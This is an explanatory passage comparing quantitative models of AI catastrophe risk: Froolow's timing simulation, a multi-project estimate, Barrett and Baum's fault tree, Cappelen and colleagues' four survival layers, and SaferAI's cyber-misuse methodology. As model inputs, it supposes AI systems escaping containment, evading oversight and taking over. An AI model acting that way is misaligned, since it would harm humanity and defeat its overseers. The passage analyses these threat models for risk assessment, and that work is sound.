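The new model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, some other disaster occurs, or researchers solve alignment so well that the danger disappears. Each step towards catastrophe still has a fixed probability, but it also takes time, and Froolow drew the times from survey answers. Across thousands of simulations, the risk from out-of-control AI was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in the version without dates. Froolow kept each step's probability at its average, so the fall of about a third came from the timing.

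The survey's median dates were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. Both dates are very uncertain, so alignment could be solved first, but a modeller who used only the medians would conclude that the solution always comes a few years too late. Suppose the medians are 2055 and 2060, and each date independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. Alignment is then solved first 41% of the time.

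This effect would be weaker if both dates depended on a shared unknown, such as the general speed of AI progress, which is likely to make both early or both late. With a correlation of 0.8 between the dates, alignment comes first only 30% of the time. Drawing the dates separately, as in Froolow's earlier method of mixing respondents' answers, would leave out this correlation.

The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% also overstates the improvement in humanity's prospects, because part of it comes from simulations in which another disaster happened before AI could cause one. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that mainly takes time. If alignment depends more on money or expertise, or consists of many partial solutions, the result could be quite different. Froolow acknowledged these limits and didn't consider the model better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. Froolow's model suits questions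 about timing, such as how much a delay would help. In the simulations, inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk of losing control of it.

### One AI project or many

A writer on LessWrong changed a different assumption, by separating the first AGI project from all the later ones. For the first project to cause a catastrophe, four things had to happen:

- the AGI has goals that give it a reason to take over (35%)
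- its developers fail to align it (25%)
- it gets access to the outside world anyway (75%)
- it is powerful enough to succeed (80%)

These multiply to 5.25%. Even with much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, the risk from the first project would be 45%, so it would still be slightly more likely than not to turn out safely.

But humanity also has to get through every later project, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The writer estimated the risk from all projects together at about 25%, by judgement rather than by formula. Five projects, each with an independent risk of 5.25%, would give 24%. The writer expected far more than five projects, but also expected their outcomes to be closely linked and the danger to fall as people gained experience and had help from aligned AIs. As with the 20 AI systems earlier, the total depends heavily on how much of the risk the projects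 share.

On these figures, about four fifths of the danger comes after the first project. The writer therefore thought it especially important to find alignment methods that keep working on more powerful systems and to limit how many organisations can build those systems.

Froolow's change to the chain lowered the estimated risk by a third, while this one multiplied it by almost five. Both changes repair real omissions, so someone who corrected only the omissions they noticed could push the estimate in either direction.

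### Trees with both kinds of gate

A fault tree can include several routes to the same event, so a modeller doesn't have to choose between one long AND and one long OR. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humans, a process they call takeoff.

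Near the top of their tree, an AND gate joins six conditions. Such a takeoff must be possible, people must build the AI that starts it, and they must fail to contain it. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting on them.

The gates below these are OR gates, because most of the conditions can come about in more than one way. People might build the first self-improving AI from a new design, or by copying a human brain into a computer, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan and running the simulation. At many points, Barrett and Baum added an "other" branch to allow for routes they hadn't thought of. Somebody would still have to estimate the probability of each of these branches, and the car experiments suggest that people would estimate it too low.

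Gates are easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, which describes an OR gate. But they then explain that the AI has to take off and also escape containment, which describes an AND gate. If each defence had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of losing containment would be 75% with the OR gate and 25% with the AND gate.

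In the part of the tree about how people might give the AI safe goals, the gates were deliberately left undecided and labelled "AND/OR?". People could build in up to four kinds of safety measure before takeoff, guide the AI during takeoff, or do both. Nobody knows whether one good measure would be enough or whether the AI would need all of them. For instance, stable goals may be useless if they are the wrong goals, but an AI that accepts correction may not need the right goals at the start.

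Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. They assigned no numbers, but a simple example shows how the choice of gates can change the risk estimate. Suppose the four built-in measures and guidance during takeoff each have a 50% chance of failing, independently of one another.

| The built-in measures fail if | The goals end up unsafe if | Chance of unsafe goals |
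|---|---|---|
| All four fail | The built-in measures and the guidance both fail | 3% |
| Any one fails | The built-in measures and the guidance both fail | 47% |
| All four fail | Either the built-in measures or the guidance fails | 53% |
| Any one fails | Either the built-in measures or the guidance fails | 97% |

Weighting the rows equally gives an average of 50%. Every row uses the same inputs, so the whole range from 3% to 97% comes from uncertainty about which gates to use.

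The MTAIR team proposed a simpler way to combine the two views, by building a second complete model and comparing it with Carlsmith's. It suggested starting from a report in which avoiding catastrophe depends on technical alignment, good deployment decisions, and coordination. It also suggested a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, with one step each for when AGI arrives, how difficult alignment is, and whether a misaligned AGI takes over. Because the last step is broad, it is less likely to exclude some kind of takeover by accident.

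### Four layers of safety

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start by assuming that very powerful AI would destroy humanity, then identify four ways this could fail to happen. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, it might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on their work, welcomes this approach as a reversal of the usual debate, in which people assume humanity will survive and then consider what could go wrong.

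Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the risk is the product of four conditional probabilities of failure.

| Outlook | Chance that each layer works: barriers, ban, alignment, oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
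| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each layer a ninth of the optimist's chance of working and ends up with 6,561 times the risk. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴), which shows that even a four-step calculation can contain mistakes.

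They think the difficulties facing each layer rule out the strong optimist's figures, and the risk is at least 5%. In one of their arguments, someone gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful.

This model is conjunctive, since catastrophe requires every layer to fail, but its omissions raise the risk estimate, whereas omissions from Carlsmith's model lower it. Each layer counts as working only if it saves humanity, so there is no separate route to catastrophe that the model could omit, but it could omit a fifth way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues say that a layer could be added for "other survival stories" but don't calculate its effect. If such a layer had a 20% chance of working after the first four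 had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%.

A product of conditions for catastrophe can therefore also be too high, if they can all hold and humanity still survives.

Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's either. They consider the next few thousand years, and their definition of destruction includes a future in which people are alive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

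### What current AI risk models do

The most detailed quantitative models of AI risk now concern misuse, especially cyberattacks, for which there are records of past incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach of the non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI splits the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It then breaks the chance of success into steps, much as in a fault tree.

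Experts estimate each number for AI systems of different abilities, using test results as a guide. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to write a certain kind of malware if it has an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess and a range, and Monte Carlo propagation turns these estimates into a distribution for the total damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of attack. In almost all of them, the range of possible damage widens as the AI becomes more capable.

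According to Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, most current models assume that the input estimates are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. An attack needs both, so ignoring the link makes the average estimate too low, as in the six-step example with one coin. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This keeps the tree simple but doesn't remove unknowns that affect several estimates. Asking about an AI of a stated ability helps more because it fixes one of the most important unknowns.

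Modelling every link between inputs would take a lot of work. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a good reason to use fewer inputs, since the correlations would themselves be guesses and could add more uncertainty than they removed.

The main alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others. Each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it, so the network can represent dependence directly, including the effect of defences on attacks. But the number of probabilities doubles with each yes-or-no cause added, so a yes-or-no variable with three such causes needs 8 and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Most models of either kind describe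 a single moment. The experts doubted that their builders have the resources to keep up with AI.

A model can understate risk by leaving out pathways to harm. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in their example, and recommend modelling only the most important ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that models with such partial coverage may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help decide which precautions to take first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

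A model can also omit pathways within a step. Experts who estimate whether a skilled attacker will break into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the modeller divides that step into particular techniques, the experts can consider only the techniques listed. They may also picture different attacks when they estimate different parts, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than a single broad estimate.

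They tested their review process by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that reviewers can spot a wrong number, but they didn't test whether he would notice a missing step or route.

Murray and colleagues also intend their method to work for loss of control, but that will be harder because there are no past cases from which to choose scenarios or estimate how often they begin. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) predicts that much of the uncertainty will last as long as developers build AI in the current way, because they can't fully explain their systems' behaviour, and behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings. Cybersecurity also has a widely used catalogue of attack steps that different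 teams can start from. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for loss of control, so each team still has to decide for itself which steps and routes belong in the model.
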